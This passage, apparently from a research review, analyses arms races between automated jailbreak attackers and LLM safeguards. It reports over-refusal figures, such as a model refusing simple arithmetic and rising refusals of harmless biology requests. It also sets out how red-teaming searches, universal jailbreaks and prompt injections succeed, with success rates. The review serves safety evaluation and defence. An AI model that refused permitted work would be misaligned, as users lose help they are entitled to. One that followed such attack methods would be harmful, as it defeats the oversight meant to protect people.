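In the theorem's game, the attacker sends a prompt and the defender replies. The score is −1 if the reply is harmful and between 0 and 1 if it is safe, with 0 for a bare refusal. The defender maximizes the score and the attacker minimizes it. Suppose they have reached an equilibrium in which one prompt still gets a harmful reply.

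1. The attacker could send this prompt every time and bring the score to −1. Since the attacker can't gain by changing strategy at an equilibrium, the score must already be −1.
2. The defender could refuse everything, which would raise the score to at least 0.
3. But the defender can't gain by changing strategy at an equilibrium either. This is a contradiction, so no such prompt exists.

The defender is then safe against every prompt, including prompts that never came up in training. For this to hold for a real model, five premises have to be true:

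- the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss;
- the judge is reliable;
- the attacker can produce any prompt;
- the defender has a safe reply to every prompt;
- training converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards are not quite zero-sum. Both roles earn points for keeping to a format, and the attacker earns more for preserving the intent of the original request, without taking any from the opponent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues reply that these points stand in for rules about which strategies are allowed. They argue that the game is zero-sum within those rules, and that the trained players will come close to obeying them if the penalty for breaking them is large enough. This is a reasonable repair to the argument, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty must be. Their evidence that they set it high enough is that the defender's replies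 in training became almost entirely harmless, which could also happen if the attacker stalled.

The theorem counts a reply as harmful only if the judge scores it as harmful, so the defender can still give a dangerous answer at equilibrium if the judge mistakes it for a safe one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues address the concern that their model merely learned to score well with its judge. Training with a different judge also made the model safer, fewer attacks succeeded when separate judges scored the replies, and scores improved on benchmarks that come with their own labels. This is good evidence that the model became safer on average, but the theorem covers every possible prompt, so it requires a judge that makes no mistakes on any of them.

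No real attacker can produce every prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites the requests it receives, and training penalises it for drifting far from the original model. Wen and colleagues found that what their attacker explores depends heavily on the examples it starts from. To address the problem of the extra rewards, Liu, Jiang and colleagues restated their theorem to cover only attackers that obey the rules. The narrower guarantee doesn't cover attackers outside the laboratory who break those rules.

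Step 2 of the proof by Liu, Jiang and colleagues relies on a defender that refuses every prompt. They assume that a refusal scores zero because it is safe but unhelpful, and note that this fits most reward models in safety training. But their restated theorem also requires the defender not to refuse harmless requests, which rules out a defender that refuses everything. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers all harmless ones safely, but it would then assume that the defender can tell the two apart without error, which is the hardest part of the problem.

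Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one, and they accept that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice. In rock-paper-scissors, two adapting populations can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Researchers can test for an equilibrium by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker does better than the old one, the old attacker and the defender were not at an equilibrium.

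Wen and colleagues also object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. Suppose a defender's replies to some prompt are harmful half of the time, scoring −1, and safe and helpful the other half, scoring 1, for an average of 0. If the attacker's usual prompts all lead to refusals, which also score 0, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt the attacker never sends. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though half of the defender's replies to that prompt would be harmful.

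MAGIC therefore aims for a stricter condition, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. At this equilibrium the defender never gives a harmful reply, because any chance of doing so would lower its score below that of a safe reply. The proof assumes that the judge is reliable and that every prompt has a safe reply. Wen and colleagues call such an equilibrium generally intractable to compute for large language models, and their alternating training only approximates it.

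### An attacker from outside the training run

Qi and colleagues tested DARWIN's attacker on defenders that other groups had trained with MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment and then released. Lifelong Safety Alignment is an earlier system in which an attacker model learns from records of successful jailbreaks and the defender trains on the attacker's prompts. DARWIN's attacker succeeded over 92% of the time against every defender. If MAGIC's defenders had reached the equilibrium in its theorem, and DARWIN's and MAGIC's judges had agreed, the success rate against them would have been zero.

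The 92% result means that the protection was far from complete, but not that training with a partner achieved nothing. In DARWIN's main tests, the attacker can query the target up to 60 times per request. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would report at least one success in 60 replies about 45% of the time, even if all 60 were safe. The attacker also succeeded on 94% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.5 and 78% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, both far more capable than the models that MAGIC trained.

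MAGIC's own tests help separate these two questions because they compare the same model before and after training. The table gives attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later system that builds its own library of strategies, and X-Teaming plans attacks that span several turns of conversation.

| Attack | Before training | After training | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
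| Fixed jailbreaks from WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 2.3% | 94% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 74% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% | 49% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% | 27% |
| X-Teaming, any of ten strategies | 94.9% | 85.4% | 10% |

The defender became safer against every attack, so some of its robustness carries over to attackers it never trained with. But the improvement was smallest against the attacks that had worked best before training. Part of this pattern may come from the use of different judges. Qwen3Guard, the safety classifier that supplied the training rewards, also scored the fixed jailbreaks, while GPT-4o scored GCG and the two AutoDAN systems.

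The choice of judge also complicates comparing MAGIC with Self-RedTeam. On the fixed jailbreaks, Wen and colleagues measured 2.3% for their own defender and 25.5% for Self-RedTeam's, which had trained with a different judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and AutoDAN as the attacker, the figures were 24.4% and 30.3%. Separate models may well be better than a shared one, but probably by much less than the first comparison suggests.

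Self-RedTeam's defender also resists attacks from its training partner better than attacks from other methods. During training, it gave harmless replies to nearly all of its partner's attacks. After training, AutoDAN still succeeded against the three Qwen models 11 to 45% of the time, and X-Teaming 62 to 80%. These rates were all lower than before training, some only slightly.

A classifier can do well on fixed benchmarks and still have almost no resistance to an adaptive attacker. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues took from HarmBench. DARWIN's attacker, which could disguise requests from the same benchmark and try again after a failure, got 99.7% of them through. DARWIN's own classifier averaged 95.0% on fixed benchmarks of this kind, which doesn't measure how it would fare against an attacker who ran a new search.

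OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the same attacker was then tested against GPT-5.6 in scenarios that were not part of the training, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by people in 2025, although those attacks could not adapt to it. On the separate benchmark that Schneier reported, prompt injections got past GPT-5.6 Sol in 20% of cases within 15 attempts.

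DARWIN provides the clearest sign that training a defender against an attacker that adapts to it also helps against unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues kept whole families of attack out of the training and tested the classifier on them at different stages. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% at the 50-strategy stage to 26% at the 200-strategy stage. It was still 38% at the end when the attacker evolved without feedback from the classifier, and 49% with a fixed pool of 50 strategies.

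## How fast each side adapts

A side's rate of adaptation is the improvement in its results against a fixed opponent, as in a cross-play matrix, divided by the effort or time the improvement took. For example, an attacker that uses 1,000 queries to raise its success rate against a frozen safeguard from 20% to 30% has a rate of ten percentage points per 1,000 queries. The size of DARWIN's strategy pool is not enough to compare the speed of the two sides, because it measures neither time nor effort.

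### The choice of unit

The faster side in one unit may be the slower side in another. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak and the developer then blocks it, with these invented figures:

| Unit | Attacker | Developer | Faster side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Calendar time | 2 days | 5 days | Attacker |
| Expert time | 12 hours | 8 hours | Developer |
| Queries to the model | 50,000 | 3,000, to test the patch | Developer |
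| Money | $2,000 | $10,000 | Attacker |

Calendar time determines how long a jailbreak stays usable. The expert time needed to produce one limits who can do it. A company can count queries and close the accounts that send too many. Money matters most when the search is automatic, because the attacker can buy more searching.

Iterations are the hardest unit to compare, because each one produces a whole program in the password game but only one prompt in Rainbow Teaming. New defenders in the password game stopped all 18 attackers within ten iterations, while the fresh Rainbow Teaming search took 2,000 to reach a 39% attack success rate against the fine-tuned Llama 2.

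How long a search takes in calendar time depends on how many GPUs run it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. That would take about 80 years on one GPU, but about three days on 10,000.

### A gap that stays the same

A simple model shows how two speeds combine. Put the safeguard and the attacker on a line, where a position further along means a stronger safeguard or a stronger attack. In each round the safeguard moves ahead by a distance *k*, and the attacker then closes a fraction *r* of the gap. If the gap at the end of one round is *g*, the gap at the end of the next is

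(1 − *r*)(*g* + *k*).

The gap stops changing when this equals *g*, which happens at

*g* = *k*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With *k* = 10, an attacker that closes half the gap each round ends up 10 behind, and one that closes a fifth ends up 40 behind. If both sides start level, the gap develops like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
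| *r* = 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10 |
| *r* = 0.2 | 8 | 14.4 | 19.5 | 23.6 | 35.7 | 40 |

A developer who watched only the first four rounds against the slower attacker would see the safeguards' lead keep growing, and might wrongly conclude that the attacker was falling too far behind to catch up.

Once the gap has settled, both sides still move 10 each round. After another 100 rounds, each is 1,000 further along and the attacker is just as far behind. This is a Red Queen state. The size of the gap doesn't show how fast the two sides are moving, because a safeguard that moves 20 per round against an attacker that closes two thirds of the gap also produces a gap of 10.

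The model leaves out sudden jumps. An attacker who finds a new kind of weakness or switches to a better search method may close nearly all the gap at once.

It also has only one attacker. If ten attackers each close a fifth of the gap per round and an eleventh closes half, the safeguard's real lead is its lead over the eleventh, which is 10. Once the eleventh publishes its prompts, the lead over the other ten also falls to 10.

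The third omission is over-refusal, which may eventually keep the safeguard from advancing by the same distance each round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of biology requests by SecureBio, an outside evaluator. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. If a developer had to stop advancing the safeguard to avoid refusing more harmless requests, *k* would drop to zero and an attacker with *r* = 0.5 would halve the remaining gap every round.

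### Falling too far behind

In 1993 the biologists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled a species whose ideal form keeps shifting, for instance because the climate is warming. The species lags further behind the ideal if the environment changes faster, selection is weaker or the population has less genetic variation. Animals far from the ideal leave fewer offspring, so above a critical rate of environmental change, births no longer make up for deaths and the species dies out.

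An attack search can fall too far behind in a similar way. Its gap is widest just after the safeguard moves, and this peak settles at *k*/*r*. Suppose the search gets no useful scores once the gap exceeds 40, because every prompt fails equally badly. The search will then eventually stop getting useful scores if the safeguard moves more than 40*r* per round. That limit is 20 for the attacker that closes half the gap each round and 8 for the one that closes a fifth. Against a safeguard that moves 10 per round, the slower attacker gets useful scores for seven rounds and none in the eighth, which is called disengagement. A graph of the first seven rounds would give little warning of it.

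In practice the signal probably fades gradually. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modelled animals whose running speeds vary within each species, with a standard deviation of 1, and in which the faster animal wins each chase. A small gain in average speed changes the share of successful attacks by an amount proportional to

*e*^(−*gap*²/4).

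If one species is faster by 2, a small gain in speed is worth 37% as much as it would be if they were equally fast. At a difference of 4, it is worth only 2% as much. The slower side therefore gains less from improving when it most needs to improve. Even so, both species often ended up getting faster at the same pace, and the share of successful attacks held steady between 0 and 1. In other cases the predators got so far ahead that nearly every attack succeeded.

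A warming climate keeps changing whether or not a species keeps up, but a developer who retrains on successful attacks runs out of training data once the attacks fail. The safeguard then changes more slowly or stops changing, which gives the attacker time to catch up. Retraining alone may therefore rarely keep the safeguard changing faster than the critical rate for long. Unlike an extinct species, an attacker who falls behind can also return with a new search method or someone else's prompts.

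### What a doubled search cost buys

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much longer an attacker has to search against a defended model. A classifier first picks out suspicious requests. A guard model then replaces each one with a summary of what the user wants, a list of the risks and instructions for a safe answer, and the target model receives only this replacement. The researchers trained the guard repeatedly on its own successes and failures against two attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo.

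Li and colleagues froze the guard for the tests, so only the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, could adapt, although they call the system co-evolving. AutoDAN-Turbo had up to 20 iterations to get past the safeguards on each of 320 harmful requests.

| Target | Attack success, no added defence | Attack success, EvoDefense | Mean iterations, no added defence | Mean iterations, EvoDefense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
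| Qwen-7B-chat | 30.5% | 6.3% | 7.86 | 15.60 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 7.5% | 8.90 | 15.63 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 38.4% | 5.6% | 7.50 | 16.65 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 45.3% | 11.3% | 6.10 | 15.30 |

The means appear to cover only successful attacks. On Qwen without the defence, 69.5% of attacks failed, so counting each failure as 20 iterations would have made the mean at least 13.9.

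For Qwen, successful searches became about twice as long with EvoDefense. But the attacker also uses iterations on failed attacks. If every failed attack used all 20 iterations, the attacker needed about 53 iterations per success without EvoDefense and about 313 with it, nearly six times as many.

The means also suggest that the test ended too early. If an attack had the same small chance of success at every iteration, successes would be spread evenly between 1 and 20, with a mean of about 10. With EvoDefense the mean was above 15 on all four targets, so successes became more frequent towards the end. A limit of 40 iterations might well have produced a much higher success rate. Prompts that AutoDAN-Turbo had developed against Qwen without the defence succeeded 4.4% of the time against EvoDefense, and a new search of up to 20 iterations raised this only to 6.3%.

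A sixfold increase in the attacker's cost may not last. If the price of an iteration halved every year, the cost would return to its original level in about two and a half years. AutoDAN-Turbo also keeps a library of strategies, so what it learns from one difficult request can shorten the next search. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without searching.

In the lag model, a single improvement to the safeguard gives the defender only a temporary lead, so the defender has to keep improving it to stay ahead. Li and colleagues have some evidence that their guard can keep improving. After they trained it on a third attack method, the success rate on Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 6.3% to 3.1% for prompts from PAIR, which the guard had not trained on, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo. However, these prompts came from searches against the undefended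 model, so the test doesn't show how much of the lost success a new search against the defended model would have recovered. The guard did little damage to ordinary answers, lowering Qwen's score on a test of general helpfulness from 79.8% to 78.0%.

### Expert hours against deployed safeguards

The best figures on deployed safeguards come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation. By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, though the time they needed varied enormously.

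| Date | System | Harmful requests | Time to a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–2025 | A leading model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Another leading model | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often "within hours" |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, but that figure is probably from the same test, so it shouldn't count as a second result.

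The time experts needed for a jailbreak rose about fortyfold, from ten minutes to seven hours, while companies were adding more layers of safeguards. But in the ten-minute case, experts only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, whereas in the seven-hour case they had to develop a new jailbreak. Part of the difference therefore depends on what other attackers had published. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak and the developer didn't patch it, the next expert might need only minutes.

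The table can't show whether safeguards have stopped improving since 2025, because its earlier rows cover biology and its later rows cover cyberattacks. Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, found that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The six hours needed for cyberattacks in 2026 could therefore be a large improvement in a category that developers used to defend poorly.

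When testing GPT-5.6, the institute could see the exact wording of the safeguard's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback from the classifiers. Ordinary attackers have none of these, so they would probably need longer. The institute also expects novices to need far longer than its experts.

By September 2026, attacks appeared to have become harder. Four private teams tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one, which included leaving the model's abilities intact. But OpenAI's automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that made the model help develop cyberattacks. OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for part of this work, counting only the target model's computation. This figure can't be compared directly with the 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6,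 because more efficient attackers can do more per GPU-hour.

### From report to patch

Developers publish much less about how fast they adapt. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute broke through them, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

The GPT-5.6 card at least puts an upper limit on how long fixes took. Four private teams got access on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it had dealt with all their findings before the launch. The card is dated 9 July, so no fix took longer than 36 days, and some may have taken only hours. The Astra card describes a rapid repair process but gives no times. It would be useful to know the median time from report to fix and how often a new search succeeds against the fixed version.

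The new search matters because developers usually report success against the jailbreak they have just patched. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the company's best automated jailbreak with safeguards on, and 0% after further changes. The UK institute's experts reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected to find similar ones again.

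A simple calculation shows why patch time matters as much as search time. Suppose an attacker searches without pause until a jailbreak works, uses it until the developer blocks it, and then starts again. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

time to patch / (time to find + time to patch).

If an attacker takes 7 hours to find a jailbreak and the developer takes 24 hours to patch it, the attacker has a working jailbreak 77% of the time. If patching takes 36 days, the share is over 99%. Either doubling the search time to 14 hours or halving the patch time to 12 hours reduces the 77% to 63%. The developer has to notice the jailbreak before fixing it, so an attacker who keeps quiet can extend the time to patch considerably.

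Replacing the whole model can improve resistance to jailbreaks much more than a patch can. OpenAI tested several models, without their outer safeguards, on prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the prompts in one category of biological risk, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. The two system cards appeared eight weeks apart. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra, so the gain extended beyond familiar attackers. However, none of the prompts were adapted to Astra itself.

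### Running for life or for dinner

One side may adapt faster because it has more to lose. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, but a fox that loses only misses a meal and may still breed. Selection for speed should therefore be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should stay ahead.

McLean and colleagues tested the argument mathematically and found that it holds only under certain conditions. In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey if

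*b* < (*ap*)² × (*N*predators / *N*prey) × (*μ*predators / *μ*prey).

*b* is how sensitive predators are to going hungry, *a* is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, and *p* is the share that succeed. *N* is the number of animals, and *μ* is their death rate from other causes. Suppose each predator makes ten attacks per unit of time, a fifth of them succeed, and the death rates from other causes are equal. With ten prey per predator, *b* has to be below 0.4 for selection to be stronger on the prey. With 100 prey per predator, it has to be below 0.04, so selection can easily become stronger on the predators, because prey that hardly ever meet a predator gain little from being able to outrun one. This is called the rare-enemy principle.

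Under the life-dinner principle, selection should instead be stronger on the attacker when the attacker is a parasite. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* explains that a parasite generally dies if its host defeats it, while an infected host usually just leaves fewer offspring. A prompt in an evolutionary search is more like the parasite than the fox, because the search discards prompts that fail, while a developer keeps and repairs a safeguard that has failed.

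An attacker usually loses only one query when an attempt fails. A successful attempt does the developer little harm if it produces a rude joke, but possibly a great deal if it helps someone make a weapon. If the life-dinner principle applies, safeguards should be strongest where failure does the most harm, and Davies's figures of five hours and ten minutes fit this well. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in a narrow set of requests. The AI Security Institute also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack, and it thinks the developer's effort matters most. But it suggests the gap between categories may also exist because requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without over-refusal.

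The rare-enemy principle, that a species adapts slowly to an enemy it seldom meets, probably works against the defender. Nearly all of a deployed model's users are harmless, so the developer is under constant pressure to reduce over-refusal but only occasional pressure from attackers. An attack search is under constant pressure to adapt because every query tests it against the safeguard.

Jailbreaks and patches can spread much faster than biological adaptations. A faster rabbit can pass its speed only to its descendants, over many generations, while a developer who patches a hosted model protects every user at once. Attackers have an advantage because only one of them has to succeed. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak on a given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and that person can share it with everyone else within minutes. A patch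 can make every shared copy useless just as quickly, so the outcome depends heavily on how soon the developer learns of the jailbreak.

The developer loses this advantage if people can download the model. The developer cannot patch downloaded copies, and users can switch off any separate classifier and remove the model's trained refusals with little compute. In the lag model, *k* is zero from the day of release.

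## What designed contests show about uncontrolled ones

Nobody decides who attacks a deployed model, what they want from it or when the contest ends. In a laboratory a researcher decides all of this, and most of the evidence on co-evolving attacks and safeguards comes from laboratories. To apply it elsewhere, one needs an argument like this:

1. In laboratory contests, attacks vary, new attacks inherit features from old ones, and successful attacks last longer.
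2. All of this also happens outside the laboratory.
3. The same ingredients produce the same dynamics.
4. Deployed systems will therefore show Red Queen dynamics.

Kumar and colleagues think this conclusion is likely because people are deploying more systems built on language models, and these systems will interact with each other. They support this only with a review of language models in cybersecurity. More interaction does make each side more likely to change because of the other. But Red Queen dynamics also require the two sides' relative standing to stay roughly the same, which doesn't follow from interaction alone.

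### Variation, inheritance and retention

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts came from 803 accounts, and 79% of them shared jailbreaks only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each.

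Grouping the prompts by textual similarity produced 131 families. The small families lasted 42 days on average and the large ones 208. Shen, Chen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts attract more variants and so last longer. However, family size alone would produce some of this difference. Two prompts dated at random within a year are about four months apart on average, while the first and last of ten are about ten months apart. Similar text is also imperfect evidence of descent, since it doesn't show who copied whom.

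Tensor Trust, an online game, provides better evidence. Players write instructions for a language model that guards their account and try to talk other players' models into granting access. The attacks are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Players can read every attack on their own account, so researchers know which attacks each player could have copied. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 and compared the attacks each player received with similar attacks circulating at the same time that never reached that player.

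Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, but only 0.03% of the comparison attacks. They rarely reused near-misses, in which the model began by granting access but added more words, which the game counted as a failure. Whether players copied an attack therefore depended on whether it had actually succeeded. Of the successful attacks that made a model grant access directly, 23% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it.

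Variation, inheritance and retention therefore occur among thousands of people acting independently. But the game's designers made copying unusually easy. Outside the game, the victim of a jailbreak is usually a company with no interest in reusing it, and attackers can only copy what others share. Shen, Chen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites, compared with a typical lag of 23 days for families first seen on Reddit or Discord.

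### The same ingredients, different dynamics

Contests that all have variation, inheritance and selection can still have different dynamics, even in controlled experiments. The same bacterium and phage had an arms race in laboratory cultures but fluctuated in soil. In Core War, cycles became rarer when new warriors had to face more of the earlier champions. The outcome must therefore also depend on other conditions, and in a laboratory the designer sets most of them.

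One of these conditions is the fitness function. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one attacker against a learning defender and another against a frozen one, rewarding both attackers only for success.

| Attacker updates | Variety kept, learning defender | Variety kept, frozen defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 89% | 50% |
| 24 | 55% | 52% |

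After 12 updates, a learning defender seemed to keep the attacks varied, much as in Self-RedTeam's experiments. After 24 updates, the difference between the two conditions had almost disappeared. From the start, successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general, so rewarding success alone probably narrows the attacks whatever the defender does. Each condition had only one run, and the two runs already differed before the defender's first update, so chance may explain part of the early gap. The defender also learned from at most 64 attacks per update, and training on more might have had a larger effect.

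Attackers outside the laboratory seek different rewards, such as a crude joke, working malware or other users' admiration. Popularity may make a jailbreak less useful, because the developer is more likely to notice a prompt that thousands of people use. This would resemble the negative frequency-dependent selection that keeps hosts and parasites changing. AutoDAN and Rainbow Teaming lack this pressure because a prompt's score doesn't depend on how many people use it.

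A failed attempt in a laboratory uses a little computation, but outside the laboratory it may lead the company running the model to close the attacker's account. This risk gives attackers reason to try fewer prompts and think longer about each one.

People may not improve as an evolutionary search does, even with many attempts and plenty of feedback. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, yet the success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant. This may be partly because a repeated text counted only once for each model and task, and because participants could move on to a new task after succeeding. A few skilled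 people disproportionately influenced the results, so the average may hide improvement by individuals.

Contest designers also decide who can attack whom. In early versions of Tensor Trust, the highest-ranked players couldn't attack the lowest-ranked ones. According to *Tensor Trust* (2023), this discouraged the best players from inventing interesting attacks, so the designers replaced the ban with a looser restriction. The pairing rule thus affected how much new variation the players produced. No one can set such a rule for jailbreaks outside contests, where attackers choose their own targets.

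### Many safeguards on different schedules

Most laboratory contests have one attacking side and one defending side, which move together or in turn. Raj and Deb point out that the web may have thousands of separate attacker lineages, and that attackers and defenders there have to find each other. They favour a method in which one population evolves while the other waits, but say it is not yet known whether this still works with many populations that update on different schedules.

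These schedules matter because the same attack often works on several models. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked on several model families and in 21 of the competition's 41 tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports that attacks found on one model often worked on others, and warns that different AI systems could fail together.

Suppose five companies defend against the same jailbreak, and each has an independent 80% chance of having blocked it at any given time. The chance that it still works against at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In a contest with a single defender, a search would probably drop the prompt once that defender blocked it. With five defenders, people have a reason to keep using and varying it, so it remains available if one company later weakens its safeguard.

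In 2023 the contest was closer to one between jailbreak writers and a single developer. On FlowGPT, a website where users had to name the model each prompt was for, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. We may therefore learn little from that year's evidence about a market with several leading developers.

Tensor Trust had many attackers and many defenders, and they responded to each other. Successful strategies spread until most active accounts could resist them, which produced waves of different strategies. Chen and colleagues found that owners of broken accounts who returned within a week changed their defence in 78% of cases. Attacks from the same family then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against those players, relative to other defenders. This is good evidence of reciprocal adaptation without a central training loop, although the game's rules gave every player a reason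 to attack, defend and copy.

### What happened to shared jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 released in 2023. The table gives the share of disallowed questions that each version answered.

| Version | No jailbreak | Prompts from the 11 largest families | Best of these prompts | Sample of prompts from other families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
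| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The first column is high because many of the questions were about topics such as political campaigning or legal advice, which the model often answered anyway. The old prompts lost little of their effect between March and June, but most of it by November. By then, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak than without one. The November version even refused simple arithmetic when the prompt included one of the jailbreaks that had stopped working. The safeguard had therefore probably learned to recognise the jailbreaks themselves, which is good evidence that the defender had adapted to them. But rewording the prompts raised their average success from 10% to between 27% and 39%, and three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than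 80% of the time without rewording.

A new model can also resist an old jailbreak by chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models, some of which differed only in the random choices made during training. When they repeated the initial training with a new random seed, the best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in only 27% of comparisons. But the prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on another trained on the same data. Chance could therefore change which jailbreak is best, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 67% to 10%. The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

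Old attacks kept getting less effective on later models. *JailMeter* (2026) applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer ones. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, because *JailMeter*'s judge didn't count answers that had drifted from the original request.

Testing a fixed defender on later jailbreaks can show whether the attacks changed as well. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the classifier every week on its own predictions held that share to about 0.3% over the whole period, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so the attacks changed slowly enough for a simple method to keep up.

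Most of the jailbreaks in this test came from a simulation. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from one website and used its visitors' votes to estimate which ones people would have used each day. They also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the classifier or didn't try to get around it. The rise in misses therefore shows that popular jailbreaks changed, but it doesn't show that safeguards caused the change.

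In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) doubt that an escalating arms race is under way. They studied more than two million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary messages. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates.

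The study counts a jailbreak as successful only if both the user's message and the reply score as toxic, so an exchange of insults would count but a polite request for dangerous instructions would not. This may explain why the study found an improvement in June even though shared jailbreaks still worked almost as well as before. Attacks can also change continually without getting more complex, as parasites do under fluctuating selection.

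The shared jailbreaks got longer, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. People might have written longer prompts in response to new safeguards, or because the new models could handle them. Longer prompts didn't work significantly better.

These studies fill only part of a cross-play matrix. Old attacks do worse against later models, and later attacks get past an old classifier more often. Either steady progress or a cycle could produce these results. None of the studies tests each month's new jailbreaks against that month's safeguards, so they can't show whether the two sides' relative standing stayed the same.

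### Selection or redesign

People can also produce such a record by deliberate redesign. One attacker might write 20 random variants of a prompt and post the only one that works. Another might study a refusal, work out its cause and write a single prompt that avoids it. Each posts one prompt that resembles an older one and works better, but only the first attacker used selection. Developers also redesign, as when they add a classifier after reading a report.

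Researchers need records of failed attempts to tell selection from redesign. If jailbreaks improve mainly through selection, there should be many failures for each success, and the changes should be no better aimed after a refusal than before it. If people mostly redesign their prompts, they should need few attempts, and their changes should address the latest safeguard. Collections of shared jailbreaks mostly lack failed attempts, because people seldom post prompts that they know have failed. The Tensor Trust logs include them. Players reused successful texts, which is a form of selection, but the changes they made to their defences after a breach look more like redesign.

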